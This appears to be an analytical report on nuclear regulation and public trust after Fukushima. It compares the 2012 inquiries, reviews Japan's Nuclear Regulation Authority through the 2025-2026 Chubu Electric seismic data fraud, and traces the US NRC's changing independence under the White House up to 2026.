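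### Four inquiries compared

Four major Japanese inquiries reported in 2012. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), which compares them, reports that they began amid "immense mistrust" because the bodies behind them suspected one another of bias.

| Inquiry | Created by | Powers and limits | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, February | Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation | No legal powers; no cooperation from TEPCO's management | Private companies carried out a national policy and could hide behind government standards |
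| TEPCO, June | The company itself | Investigated its own conduct; outside reviewers had little authority | A tsunami that nobody could have imagined |
| Diet, July | Parliament | Could demand documents | Capture of the regulators |
| Government, July | The cabinet | Appointed by the executive whose agencies it was investigating | Included divided organisation and poor sharing of information at TEPCO |

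*Lessons From Fukushima* found some signs of bias in the four inquiries but broad agreement on the fundamental problems. Their agreement is more credible because the four bodies had different interests. TEPCO's inquiry was the least independent, and the chairman of its outside review panel compared his role to a "tutor without rights".

In its defence, TEPCO argued that it had prepared several alternative ways of getting water into the reactors, but lost them all because the tsunami cut off the power. This account is fair, but TEPCO should have fixed the weakness it describes, since having several backups was of little use if one flood could disable them all.

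TEPCO later changed its public position, admitting in October 2012 that the accident had been avoidable. In March 2013 it published a reform plan, led by the engineer Takafumi Anegawa, which accepted that the disaster was partly man-made. Some departments had fiercely opposed the plan because it might harm former executives in court. The company's lawyers still argued in court filings in 2017 and 2019 that its tsunami precautions had been appropriate.

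### Captured regulator or junior partner

NISA belonged to a ministry that, like the companies, wanted more nuclear power. The term "capture" leaves this out, because it implies only that the companies turned a regulator away from its duty. The Japanese edition of NAIIC's report traced the companies' power over NISA to their close ties with that ministry. The private inquiry called the arrangement "privately administered national policy". On this view, the ministry and the companies were allies, and NISA had less power than either.

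Some of the regulators' behaviour fits this account better, because officials initiated it. NISA asked three companies to send supporters to public meetings, and the Nuclear Safety Commission's secretariat asked for the composition on blackouts. The lobbying of 2010 and the overdue earthquake checks look more like capture, because the companies resisted or delayed measures the regulators had requested or were considering.

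Brookings' *Preventing nuclear meltdown* distinguishes capture from two other kinds of regulatory failure, a lack of resources and mismanagement with poor technical expertise. One of NISA's worst mistakes was probably mismanagement. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC required American plants to have equipment and training for a total loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not tell the Japanese companies about them. The Diet commission thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had acted on them. Lobbying probably doesn't explain why NISA didn't pass them on, since the companies had little chance to oppose measures it never asked them to adopt.

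Whether the failure is called regulatory capture affects the remedy. Expert staff and public minutes would help a regulator resist lobbying, but they would help less if the regulator's own ministry wanted the reactors to run. The commission's criteria covered both problems, so its proposals did not depend on whether "capture" was the right term.

### "Made in Japan"

In the English preface, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He blamed habits such as "reflexive obedience" and reluctance to question authority, and suggested that other Japanese people in the same jobs might have done no better. The phrase "Made in Japan" does not appear in his Japanese preface, where he wrote about regulatory capture, nearly 50 years of one-party rule, and careers in which people joined an organisation after university and rose by seniority. He also mentioned a "mindset" that took all this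 for granted.

Journalists raised the difference at a press conference. In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, Ikeda (2012) agreed that TEPCO had been grossly negligent and that the government had been captured. But he pointed out that capture happens everywhere, and that a cultural explanation would let other countries assume their own plants were safe. He also accused the commission of treating existing radiation limits as too lax without checking the science, and argued that excessive evacuation had caused the greatest suffering.

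The cultural argument also makes it hard to blame the people who made the decisions, because it implies that almost anyone would have made the same ones. It fits the evidence poorly. TEPCO's civil engineers questioned their superiors and proposed action again after their first proposal failed. An NRC director had also blamed a "mindset" for Three Mile Island, an American accident that Japanese culture cannot explain.

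The preface was not necessarily the view of all ten members, so *Lessons From Fukushima* leaves it out of its comparison. In the main text the commission blamed organisations and laws rather than national character. But it declined to blame particular individuals, which some readers could also see as excusing them. Kurokawa still held to part of his argument in 2018, when he and Ninomiya called for Japanese institutions to uphold an "obligation to dissent".

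### Whether the earthquake damaged reactor 1

TEPCO attributed the accident almost entirely to the tsunami. The Diet commission suspected that this explanation suited the company, because damage from an unusually large tsunami was easier to excuse than damage from an earthquake in a country where earthquakes are common. The commission thought the shaking might have cracked a pipe in reactor 1 and caused a small leak of cooling water. If so, higher seawalls alone would not make other reactors safe.

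The evidence was indirect. Workers had seen water on the fourth floor of the reactor building just after the earthquake. Operators had shut off an emergency cooling system 11 minutes after it started because pressure was falling fast and they wanted to check for leaks. Nobody at reactor 1 remembered hearing its relief valve open, although people at reactor 2 had heard theirs. The commission also noticed that official accounts timed the tsunami by a gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore. The waves reached the plant later, so one of the emergency power supplies might have failed before the water arrived.

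A small leak would hardly have changed the pressure and water level readings, so those records could not rule one out. Over ten hours, though, it could have drained tens of tonnes of water. The commission said in the Japanese edition only that earthquake damage could not be ruled out, but the English summary in one place presents the damage as a conclusion.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority, NISA's successor, took up these questions in its interim analysis of the accident, *東京電力福島第一原子力発電所事故の分析 中間報告書* (2014). It examined the possible leak, the lost power supply, the water on the fourth floor, the relief valve and the cooling system. It concluded that the tsunami had knocked out the power supply, and it found no sign of a significant leak before the waves arrived. This makes the commission's theory unlikely. But the commission had wanted a third party to settle the matter, and people who distrusted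 regulators had a reason to discount the authority's findings.

### What the courts decided

The commission concluded that the direct causes of the accident had all been foreseeable. Criminal courts had to decide whether particular executives had foreseen the danger clearly enough to be guilty of negligence. In September 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives, Ichiro Takekuro and Tsunehisa Katsumata, who had been chairman. The court did not consider the 2002 earthquake assessment reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died the next year, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final.

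In a civil suit brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court found in July 2022 that four former TEPCO executives could have foreseen the danger and prevented the accident, and ordered them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment in June 2025 because it did not think the executives could have foreseen the tsunami.

Evacuees also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act. The Supreme Court rejected their claims in June 2022, with one of four judges dissenting. The majority reasoned that the actual tsunami was much larger than the one TEPCO's contractor had calculated, so a seawall built for the smaller wave would probably not have prevented the accident. The court did not settle whether the regulator should have foreseen the danger.

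The commission was judging whether organisations had taken reasonable precautions, so the executives' acquittals do not refute its findings. Regulators should act on a risk long before there is enough evidence to convict anyone. But the result was hard for evacuees to accept, because the commission had called the accident foreseeable and preventable, yet no executive was held criminally responsible.

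### Confidence after the report

The commission argued that public confidence could not recover while people treated the accident as the error of a few individuals. It is difficult to test whether exposing regulatory capture helped restore confidence. Pew's survey ended in April 2012, before the commission reported, so the findings cannot have caused the loss of trust that Pew recorded, though they may have prolonged it.

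The clearest contemporary comment came in a June 2012 editorial, The Japan Times' *Nuclear power plant collusion* (2012), after the blackout documents became public and the government decided to restart two reactors at Oi. It argued that both events reinforced a "widespread belief" that the government was still protecting the industry. The editorial was the paper's opinion, not a measurement of public opinion, and it combined the effect of the documents with that of the unpopular restart decision. Near Three Mile Island, approval of the government's handling of the accident had also fallen after inquiries published critical reports.

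The evidence gave people good reason to trust NISA less, because the agency had not deserved the trust it had. People could also believe the commission while distrusting the agencies it described. Its hearings attracted 800,000 viewers, which shows interest, but nobody asked those viewers whether they found the commission credible.

The commission had made the Diet responsible for following up its work. By 2018, according to Kurokawa and Ninomiya, the lower house had called the commission's members to a hearing only once, and the upper house had taken no substantial action. The lower house did appoint a seven-member advisory board, chaired by Kurokawa, in May 2017, almost five years after he delivered the report.

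## Japan's new regulator and public trust, 2012 to 2026

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. The NRA films its commissioners' meetings with power companies, and in 2020 companies had to shut down running reactors because of its deadlines. But in 2023 it broadly accepted an earthquake estimate for the Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, that the plant's owner had rigged. The NRA learned of the fraud only when a whistleblower reported it in 2025.

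Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, told the Japan National Press Club in 2016 that nuclear safety regulation had hit rock bottom by the time he took over. His first concern was whether the NRA could restore trust in it.

### Independence and expertise

The Diet commission wanted a regulator that was independent, transparent, professional, in sole charge during an emergency and always ready to reform itself. The NRA is clearly more independent than NISA was, because it sits outside the industry ministry. It has the same legal standing as Japan's antitrust regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, and its chairman and four commissioners issue permits on their own authority.

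The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, in *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021), still called it "highly debatable" whether the NRA was independent enough. The Environment Ministry controls the budget and appointments of the NRA's secretariat. The American and French regulators, by contrast, take their budgets to the legislature and decide how to spend the money. The Environment Ministry has less reason than the old industry ministry to want reactors running, but a government could still weaken the NRA by denying it staff, without telling the commissioners how to decide a case.

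The law adopted the commission's "no-return rule" for officials from ministries that promoted nuclear power, but allowed unavoidable exceptions for the first five years. The NRA immediately needed people who understood reactors, and most of them already worked for the government. The exceptions helped the NRA recruit these experts, but weakened the rule while the NRA was writing its new standards and reviewing the first reactors.

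Before the Fukushima accident, a government organisation called JNES helped NISA, the regulator at the time, inspect nuclear plants. Many JNES employees had come from power companies and reactor manufacturers. Six months after the accident, it emerged that JNES had been telling companies to draft inspection checklists and then using them almost unchanged. NISA's successor, the NRA, absorbed JNES in March 2014, gaining its technical staff and some of its ties to industry.

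In 2016 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised the competence of the NRA's inspectors and found that the law did not guarantee them free access to plants. The NRA sent staff to train at the American regulator and set up its own courses. When the reviewers returned in January 2020, they found that inspectors were receiving appropriate training. A senior TEPCO official also told the foundation that inspectors had become much quicker to see what could go wrong in a plant. Companies have a reason to be polite about their inspectors, but the outside reviewers had also seen progress.

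### Meetings on camera

Whenever a commissioner meets a power company, the NRA's rules require at least one other commissioner to be there. If the meeting lasts five minutes or more, staff must film it and take minutes, and the NRA puts the recordings on its website. These rules would have made it much harder for officials to ask power companies in private for reasons to ignore long blackouts, as they did in 1992. The NRA's commissioners also meet often, 47 times in the year to March 2014, according to its annual report.

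The public could watch the NRA's decisions but had little influence over them. In June 2013 Tanaka told a committee of the House of Representatives (2013) that people had sent about 6,500 comments on the draft safety standards. The NRA made about 100 changes in response, but he said they mainly improved the wording and left the technical content basically intact. A year later, people sent more than 17,000 comments on the first reactor review, and CNIC, a citizens' group opposed to nuclear power, complained that the NRA had ignored them. The NRA had at least published its answers to the comments on the standards, so readers could judge its reasons.

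The Sasakawa Peace Foundation thought the NRA had kept its distance from companies to look independent, and so held too few public technical discussions with them. In France, the regulator, its expert advisers and the power company openly discuss better ways to regulate. Similar discussions in Japan would give the public more chances to judge whether each side knew its subject, but companies could also use them to argue for weaker rules, which is how they had influenced the old regulators.

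### What the Diet left undone

The Diet followed the commission's advice only in part. Its lower house set up a special committee on nuclear issues, which questioned Tanaka about the standards in 2013. The house later added the advisory board that Kurokawa chaired. The commission had also wanted the Diet to choose the regulator's commissioners, but the prime minister appoints them with the Diet's consent.

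The commission had also wanted further independent inquiries, but the NRA investigated the dispute over earthquake damage to reactor 1. Ten years after the accident, Asia Pacific Initiative, a private think tank, reviewed what the government had learned. It regretted that the Diet had not given the commission a way to follow up its recommendations. Shuya Nomura, a former commission member, told the reviewers that he and his colleagues would have liked to carry out a similar study but needed legal authority to meet again.

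### A plant that meets the standards

On 16 July 2014 the NRA approved a draft report finding that two reactors at the Sendai plant in southern Japan met the new standards. They were the first to pass. Tanaka then said, "that doesn't mean I'm saying they are safe", according to CNIC's *Sendai NPP passes the new regulatory requirements*.

He was trying to break with the old promise of guaranteed safety. In remarks reported by the industry association JAIF, he later explained that he kept saying nuclear power was "not absolutely safe" to show that the NRA would keep looking for improvements. By then a court in Fukui had criticised the standards as too lenient, and he was sorry that people had not understood him.

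Other officials still wanted the NRA to tell them the plant was safe. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told the Diet in February 2014 that the government would restart plants whose safety the regulators had confirmed. His chief spokesman said after the Sendai decision that this policy had not changed. But Tanaka said that a restart depended on agreement among local residents, their municipalities and others, as WISE's *Japan's nuclear power restart debates* records.

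Local leaders did not know what their role was. The governor of Shimane, another prefecture with a nuclear plant, said in a statement that day that it was unclear how the national government would ask localities to accept a restart. The council of Aira, a city near the Sendai plant, opposed the restart. Hattori (2014), writing as president of the industry group JAIF in *川内原子力発電所 1、2 号機の適合性審査の進捗に際して*, said that public trust had not recovered sufficiently and also asked for a clearer process.

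Some of the press ignored Tanaka's distinction. World Nuclear News reported in *Safety approval for first Japanese reactor restarts* that the NRA considered the plant safe to operate.

Tanaka's statement was accurate, because no set of standards can rule out an accident. But people near a plant need to know whether it is safe enough, and each authority could say that someone else had to decide that. In the United States, the law leaves that decision to the regulator.

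The gap affected evacuation planning. Municipalities within 30 kilometres of a plant have to write evacuation plans. They follow guidelines from the NRA and get help from about 50 officials in the Cabinet Office, but the NRA does not assess the plans or review the drills. A reactor could therefore pass its review even if residents could not evacuate in time. *Sendai nuclear power plant meets new safety standards* (2014), a newspaper editorial republished by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, raised this worry two days after the Sendai decision. In a survey by local newspapers for the accident's tenth anniversary, more than 60 percent of respondents in Fukui, which has 13 commercial reactors, doubted that their evacuation plan would work.

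### The deadline for a backup control centre

The 2013 standards required each plant to build a protected facility from which operators could control the reactor if terrorists seized or destroyed the main control room. The NRA first gave companies until July 2018. In January 2016 it changed the deadline to five years after it approved each plant's construction plan, which gave the first Sendai reactor until March 2020.

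In 2019 several companies said they would miss the deadline for installing a backup and asked for more time. The technical question was whether a reactor could reasonably run for a while without the backup, which the NRA had treated as less urgent than the main safety equipment. The companies argued, fairly, that a reactor would be no more dangerous the day after the deadline than the day before. The NRA refused to extend the deadlines again, replying that TEPCO had failed to keep improving safety before 2011 and that further delays would encourage the same attitude.

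Kyushu Electric shut down both Sendai reactors in the spring of 2020, and Kansai Electric shut down one reactor at Takahama that October. NISA, by contrast, had let TEPCO delay its earthquake checks for years. The foundation blamed the companies for optimistic building schedules, but also thought the NRA could have avoided some of the trouble by publicly discussing construction times with them before writing the rule.

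### How Chubu Electric rigged its earthquake data

The Hamaoka nuclear plant stands above a fault zone where scientists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut it down in 2011 at the government's request and later asked the NRA to review two reactors for a restart. The company had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience, which engineers use to decide how strong the equipment must be. In September 2023 the NRA broadly approved an estimate of 1,200 gal, twice the figure TEPCO had adopted for Fukushima Daiichi.

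Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average as its "representative wave". Its employees had actually chosen the wave they wanted first and then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company had a contractor pick favourable results from more than 1,000, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

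An invented example shows why this was hard to see from the paperwork. Suppose the peaks of 1,000 simulated waves follow a bell curve with an average of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 150 gal. The average of 20 waves picked at random would usually fall within about 70 gal of 1,000. A company that wanted a lower figure could take a wave of 800 gal and choose 19 others around it from the roughly 230 waves between 700 and 900 gal. The regulator would then receive 20 waves averaging 800 gal, with the representative one in the middle, as the stated method required.

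But if the regulator ran 20 simulations of its own, they would average about 1,000. The chance of 20 honestly run simulations averaging 800 or less would be roughly one in a billion.

Whistleblowers inside Chubu raised the problem in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA first learned of it in February 2025, from a report made through a legal channel for whistleblowers, and began questioning the company in May. Chubu then gathered and rewrote data for 69 of the 225 assessments under suspicion. It confirmed the misconduct to the NRA in December and announced it publicly on 5 January 2026.

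The NRA normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept this case secret for almost a year. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* explains that the regulator wanted to protect the whistleblower and check the report carefully. This was a sensible exception. In 2000, by contrast, the industry ministry gave TEPCO the name of an informant.

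Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman, said he suspected a cover-up. The NRA suspended its review and inspected the plant operator's headquarters. It also discussed refusing the restart and revoking the plant's permit, according to The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026).

In September 2026 a panel of outside lawyers reported to Chubu that at least 208 of the 225 assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other improper practices. The records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge. The panel dated the first falsification to about 2012, before Chubu applied for the review. It did not link the company's president or chairman directly to the manipulation. But top managers had harshly reprimanded the application team over delays, which may have pushed employees into fraud, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs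 resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

Both men resigned, and Chubu Electric decided to withdraw its application but plans to apply again. In November it announced action against seven former executives. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company asked its former chairman to return half of six months' pay and required a former head of nuclear civil engineering to return half of two years' salary. On 1 December Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reported that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories. Chubu expected an official penalty before the end of the year.

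### Whether the NRA should repeat the calculations

When the fraud became public, Koshun Yamaoka, the commissioner in charge of earthquake reviews, said he had believed that Chubu was "handling the matter sincerely" (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped*, 2026). His belief helps explain how the estimate passed. The reviewers had examined Chubu's method but had not repeated its calculations to see whether the company had followed it.

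At a parliamentary hearing on 24 November 2026, Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the lower house, asked the NRA to start making independent checks. He cited the lawyers' report, which he said showed that Chubu had feared an independent check by the NRA more than anything else. The report also suggested that such checks would have deterred some of the fraud. Yamanaka declined, according to Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper. He said the NRA was considering requiring companies to keep important data traceable, so that reviewers could follow a result back to its origin.

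Traceable records would have shown that Chubu's 20 waves came from a pool of thousands. But they would not have helped much if the company could alter them, and Chubu did rewrite its data once the NRA started asking questions. The records would have to be locked when the company made them, or held by someone else.

Independent calculations need specialist staff, and the NRA could not repeat everything a company submits. Thomas Pigford defended the American regulator in 1979 with a similar argument about testing construction work. But rerunning a simulation is much easier than retesting a building, and the NRA would need to rerun only a few simulations, without telling the company in advance which ones. Tatsumi's request seems reasonable, at least for the calculations on which a plant's whole design depends.

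The case also supports Tanaka's refusal to call a plant safe, because if the NRA had approved Hamaoka's restart, its finding would have been no more reliable than the numbers Chubu supplied.

### TEPCO and the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart

At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's plant in Niigata Prefecture, the NRA had to decide whether the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi was fit to run reactors at all. In July 2017 Tanaka told TEPCO's managers that he doubted their attitude to cleaning up Fukushima and their ability to operate other plants. "I feel a sense of danger," he said, according to The Japan Times' *Japan’s nuclear safety chief raps Tepco’s attitude on Fukushima No. 1 crisis* (2017).

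The NRA nevertheless approved the design changes for reactors 6 and 7 that December. At a press conference that day, Toyoshi Fuketa, who had succeeded Tanaka as chairman, said that there was no clear guideline for judging TEPCO's fitness and that individual commissioners had struggled with the question.

The NRA tried to solve this through the plant's safety rules, the operating commitments that a company must submit for approval. It discussed seven items beyond the usual contents with TEPCO before accepting the rules in September 2020. Fuketa said at another press conference that the review had not taken unusually long, but that the discussion had probably been more intensive because TEPCO was responsible for the accident. The NRA could later check TEPCO's conduct against these written commitments, but it could not tell in advance whether TEPCO would keep them.

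People in Niigata had their own reasons to doubt TEPCO's honesty, since the company had falsified inspection records and avoided the word "meltdown". A review of the reactors' design could not resolve those doubts. Niigata's governor accepted the restart in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed him the following month. TEPCO restarted reactor 6 in January 2026, within weeks of Chubu's admission that it had misled the NRA.

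### Surveys of trust

The surveys measure trust in the NRA only indirectly. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation concluded that the new regulator and standards had not restored public trust, relying on an October 2020 national poll by the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization (JAERO), which provides public information about nuclear power. In that poll, more people doubted that Japan could secure the safety of its plants than believed it could. But about half of the respondents took neither side, and the question covered power companies as well as the NRA. Even fewer people thought that proper evacuation plans were in place, and the NRA does not review those plans.

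| Survey | People questioned | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAERO, October 2020 | 1,200 people aged 15 to 79, nationwide | Whether Japan can secure the safety of its nuclear plants | 21.3% positive, 29.7% negative |
| JAERO, October 2020 | The same | Whether emergency plans for nearby communities are in place | 10.7% positive, 32.8% negative |
| Survey of evacuated towns, published in 2025 | 1,558 current and former residents | Trust in official information about a soil storage site | 57.7% yes or probably yes, 42.3% no or probably no |
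| JAERO, 2024 financial year | National sample | Future use of nuclear power | 18.3% keep or increase, 39.8% use for now but reduce, 33.1% don't know |
| The Asahi Shimbun, 2013 and February 2026 | National samples | Restarting reactors | 28% in favour, then 51% |

The survey of evacuated towns covered adults registered in Tomioka, Okuma and Futaba, near Fukushima Daiichi, in March 2011 who were still registered there in 2024. Researchers asked whether they trusted what public authorities told them about the site in Okuma and Futaba where the government stores contaminated soil. About 15 percent said yes and 43 percent said probably yes, which is surprisingly high for people the authorities had failed so badly.

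Survey respondents who accepted the storage site had about four times the odds of trusting the official information, after the researchers allowed for other differences. Those who worried about genetic effects from radiation had about a fifth of the odds of those who did not. Trust may make people less worried, but people who are already less worried may also find official information easier to believe, and a single survey cannot separate the two. The survey does not show that respondents trusted the NRA, because the storage site is the Environment Ministry's project. It also excluded people who had given up their registration, who may have been more distrustful.

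In JAERO's more recent survey, a record 33.1 percent of respondents did not know what Japan should do about nuclear power, 12.5 points more than a decade earlier. When asked why, a third of this group, or about 11 percent of all respondents, said they were not sure which information to trust, according to JAIF. Their uncertainty does not necessarily mean they thought the regulator was lying.

### Why support for restarts rose

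In The Asahi Shimbun's polls, support for restarting reactors rose from 28 percent in 2013 to 51 percent in February 2026. The NRA may deserve some credit, but the rise does not necessarily show renewed confidence in nuclear regulation. Respondents in JAERO's survey who favoured restarts mentioned compliance with the new standards among their reasons, along with a stable electricity supply, climate change and the economy.

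Energy prices probably mattered more. In *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, Nagata links growing support for nuclear power to worries about energy supply after Russia invaded Ukraine. Conflict in the Middle East raised fuel costs again in 2026, and ABC News links this to gradually growing acceptance. People who want cheaper electricity may support a restart without thinking any better of the regulator, and may change their minds if prices fall.

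Memory of the accident has also faded. Tanaka told journalists in 2017 that he had taken the job partly because he worried that people would gradually forget Fukushima. In JAERO's survey for the 2023 financial year, fewer people than ever before associated nuclear energy with the words "dangerous" and "uneasy". According to JAIF, JAERO thought such changes followed the amount of news about the accident and restarts. If so, opinion could turn again after another accident or scandal.

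Most of the 23-point rise in national support for restarts between 2013 and 2026 must have come from people who changed their minds, rather than from younger people replacing older ones. In the same survey, people aged 25 to 44 were the most likely to want as much nuclear power as before 2011, or more, though only 23 percent of them did. Most people aged 65 and over wanted to reduce it gradually. But if new adults had replaced a sixth of the population between 2013 and 2026, and were 20 points more favourable to restarts than the people who died, national support would have risen by only about 3 points.

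Reported support also depends on how pollsters group the answers. JAIF describes 58.1 percent of respondents in JAERO's later survey as positive about using nuclear power, but more than two-thirds of that group wanted to reduce it over time.

The Asahi Shimbun carried out its 2026 poll about a month after Chubu admitted to manipulating its earthquake data. A small majority still favoured restarts. Some supporters may not have followed the case, and others may have thought that Japan needed the electricity whatever one company had done.

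## The American regulator after Fukushima, 2011 to 2026

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to keep portable pumps and generators in case their permanent equipment failed. Its commissioners rejected some other precautions their staff recommended. A bigger change began in 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners and gave the White House power to review the agency's rules. The NRC also stopped publishing the commissioners' votes on those rules. Critics say the NRC is no longer independent, while its chairman says it still makes its own decisions.

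### Whether it could happen in the United States

More than 20 American reactors had the same type of containment as the three that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. In July 2011 a task force of senior NRC staff reported that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that running the country's reactors posed no imminent risk. It still made 12 recommendations. The first was to replace what it called a "patchwork" of rules on extreme accidents with a consistent set.

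The commissioners issued three main orders in March 2012. Every plant had to have portable equipment that could keep the fuel cool during a long loss of power. Reactors with containments like those at Fukushima needed reliable vents, so that operators could relieve pressure before the containment failed. Every plant also needed better water-level gauges in its used fuel pools, because nobody had known for certain how much water was left in the pools during the Fukushima accident. The NRC also told owners to reassess the floods and earthquakes their plants might face.

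In 2012 the staff recommended going further by adding filters to the vents, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release gas from a damaged reactor. They calculated that the filters would cost more than they were worth because a meltdown was so unlikely, but they thought the uncertainty justified another layer of protection. The commissioners required vents that would work during a meltdown but dropped the filters in 2015. In January 2019 they voted three to two against a general requirement to protect the portable equipment from the newly calculated floods and earthquakes, and chose to deal with those hazards plant by plant.

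The decision on filters depended on the estimated chance of a meltdown, which experience could not confirm. A filter's calculated benefit is proportional to that chance, so if the estimate was ten times too low, the true benefit was ten times the calculated one.

During the accident, the NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from the plant, although evacuation plans for American plants covered about ten miles. The NRC had little reliable information and chose to be cautious, but people living near those American plants could reasonably wonder which distance applied to them. Mufson (2012), in *Messages Show Conflict Within NRC After Japan's Earthquake And Tsunami*, described e-mails from those weeks that the NRC had posted on its website. They showed officials struggling to decide how to respond and how to deal with the American public, amid what one of them called "the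 fog of information" from Japan. The e-mails are good evidence that the staff were confused, but they do not show that the staff misled anyone.

Representative Edward Markey, who had proposed in 1979 to halt reactor construction, thought the NRC was adopting its new measures too slowly. In October 2011 he asked for all the commissioners' documents about Fukushima. According to Markey's office (2011), most commissioners put a restrictive marking on every document, even published news articles.

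### Orders from the White House

Before 2025 the White House did not review the NRC's rules. In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies such as the NRC to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that already reviewed most other agencies' rules. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the public now sees a draft rule only after the NRC and this office have agreed on it. If they cannot agree, the president decides.

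In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to reorganise, rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and review reactor designs within 18 months.

On the evening of Friday 13 June 2025, the White House e-mailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had criticised cuts to the federal workforce, to say that it had terminated his position. He saw the e-mail the following Monday and called his dismissal illegal. The 1974 law that created the NRC allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former commissioners and senior staff. One participant said that Trump had fired Hanson without any such cause. Another said the dismissal had a chilling effect throughout the agency and might make other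 commissioners more cautious about resisting the White House.

Presidential control does not have to weaken a safety regulator. The Kemeny Commission wanted the president to be able to dismiss the agency's administrator, but only if an outside committee oversaw the agency. The recent changes increased the president's control and reduced some outside scrutiny. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse (2026), in *Opening Remarks of Ranking Member Whitehouse*, complained that the proposed budget would cut funding for the NRC's inspector general by nearly a quarter.

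The NRC has also narrowed the work of its outside expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule, announced on 12 November, that will focus the committee on new kinds of reactor and other significant safety issues. Experts' time is limited, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. But the accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine disturbance in a conventional reactor, after the same committee had asked for more study of several possible accidents. The committee's usefulness will depend on whether it can still investigate problems that seem routine.

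### The Energy Department and the "rubber stamp"

Congress created the NRC to separate safety regulation from promoting nuclear power, now the Energy Department's job. Since 2025 the two agencies have worked together much more closely. Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, sits on a steering committee that proposes changes to the NRC, according to two people who spoke to Camacho. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. These officials spoke anonymously, so readers cannot judge how much they saw firsthand.

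David Wright, the NRC's chairman in June 2025, publicly told senators that Cohen had said the NRC would "rubber-stamp" reactors approved by the Energy and Defense Departments. Wright said he had answered, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." Another person familiar with the meeting said Wright had misrepresented Cohen, who was proposing that NRC staff take part in the Energy Department's reviews so that both agencies could work at the same time.

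The NRC adopted guidance along these lines in January 2026. Its staff can now observe a developer's work with the other departments, ask questions and give advice on safety. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, called the guidance a "good thing". He said the real test would come when the NRC considered designs that the Energy Department or the military had already approved.

In October the NRC completed a rule for such cases. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that companies can support an application with analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, location or hazards that could affect safety. Reusing test results is sensible, since repeating a good experiment would waste time. But the NRC also describes the rule as a way to make direct use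 of the departments' earlier authorisations. An authorisation includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders can see little of how the Energy Department reaches that judgement. A participant in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion pointed out that the NRC's website shows applicants' reports and the staff's reviews in detail, while the Energy Department's does not.

### The case for faster decisions

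Trump made Ho Nieh the NRC's chairman in January 2026. Nieh (2026), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, told senators that the country urgently needed more energy. He argued that investors would put their money elsewhere if they could not predict the regulator's decisions. He wants to remove "unnecessary conservatism", meaning precautions that cost money without reducing the real risk by much. A regulator can easily overlook the harm its delays cause, because failures to build reactors are not investigated the way accidents are.

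Congress also told the NRC, in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, to license reactors more efficiently. Nieh also said that the agency still makes its safety decisions independently of the Energy Department. In April he had promised that the NRC would "make and own its decisions" (Nuclear News, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). At a conference, he said the NRC should not cut itself off from the country's needs (Acharya, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, 2026).

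The agency has become faster. It gave the reactor company TerraPower a construction permit months ahead of schedule and renewed a South Carolina plant's licence in under 12 months, its quickest renewal so far. On 9 November it approved construction of four small reactors at a chemical site in Texas, the third advanced reactor project it had cleared in 2026. *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (August, 2026) reports that the staff finished the safety review a month early.

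Senator Whitehouse praised much of this record but drew the opposite conclusion from it, that the NRC could do its job without political interference. He quoted TerraPower's chief executive, who said the company had started to see progress at the NRC at least four or five years earlier. If so, the executive orders cannot explain all of the improvement, although they may have added to it.

White House review has slowed some work. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025. It went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

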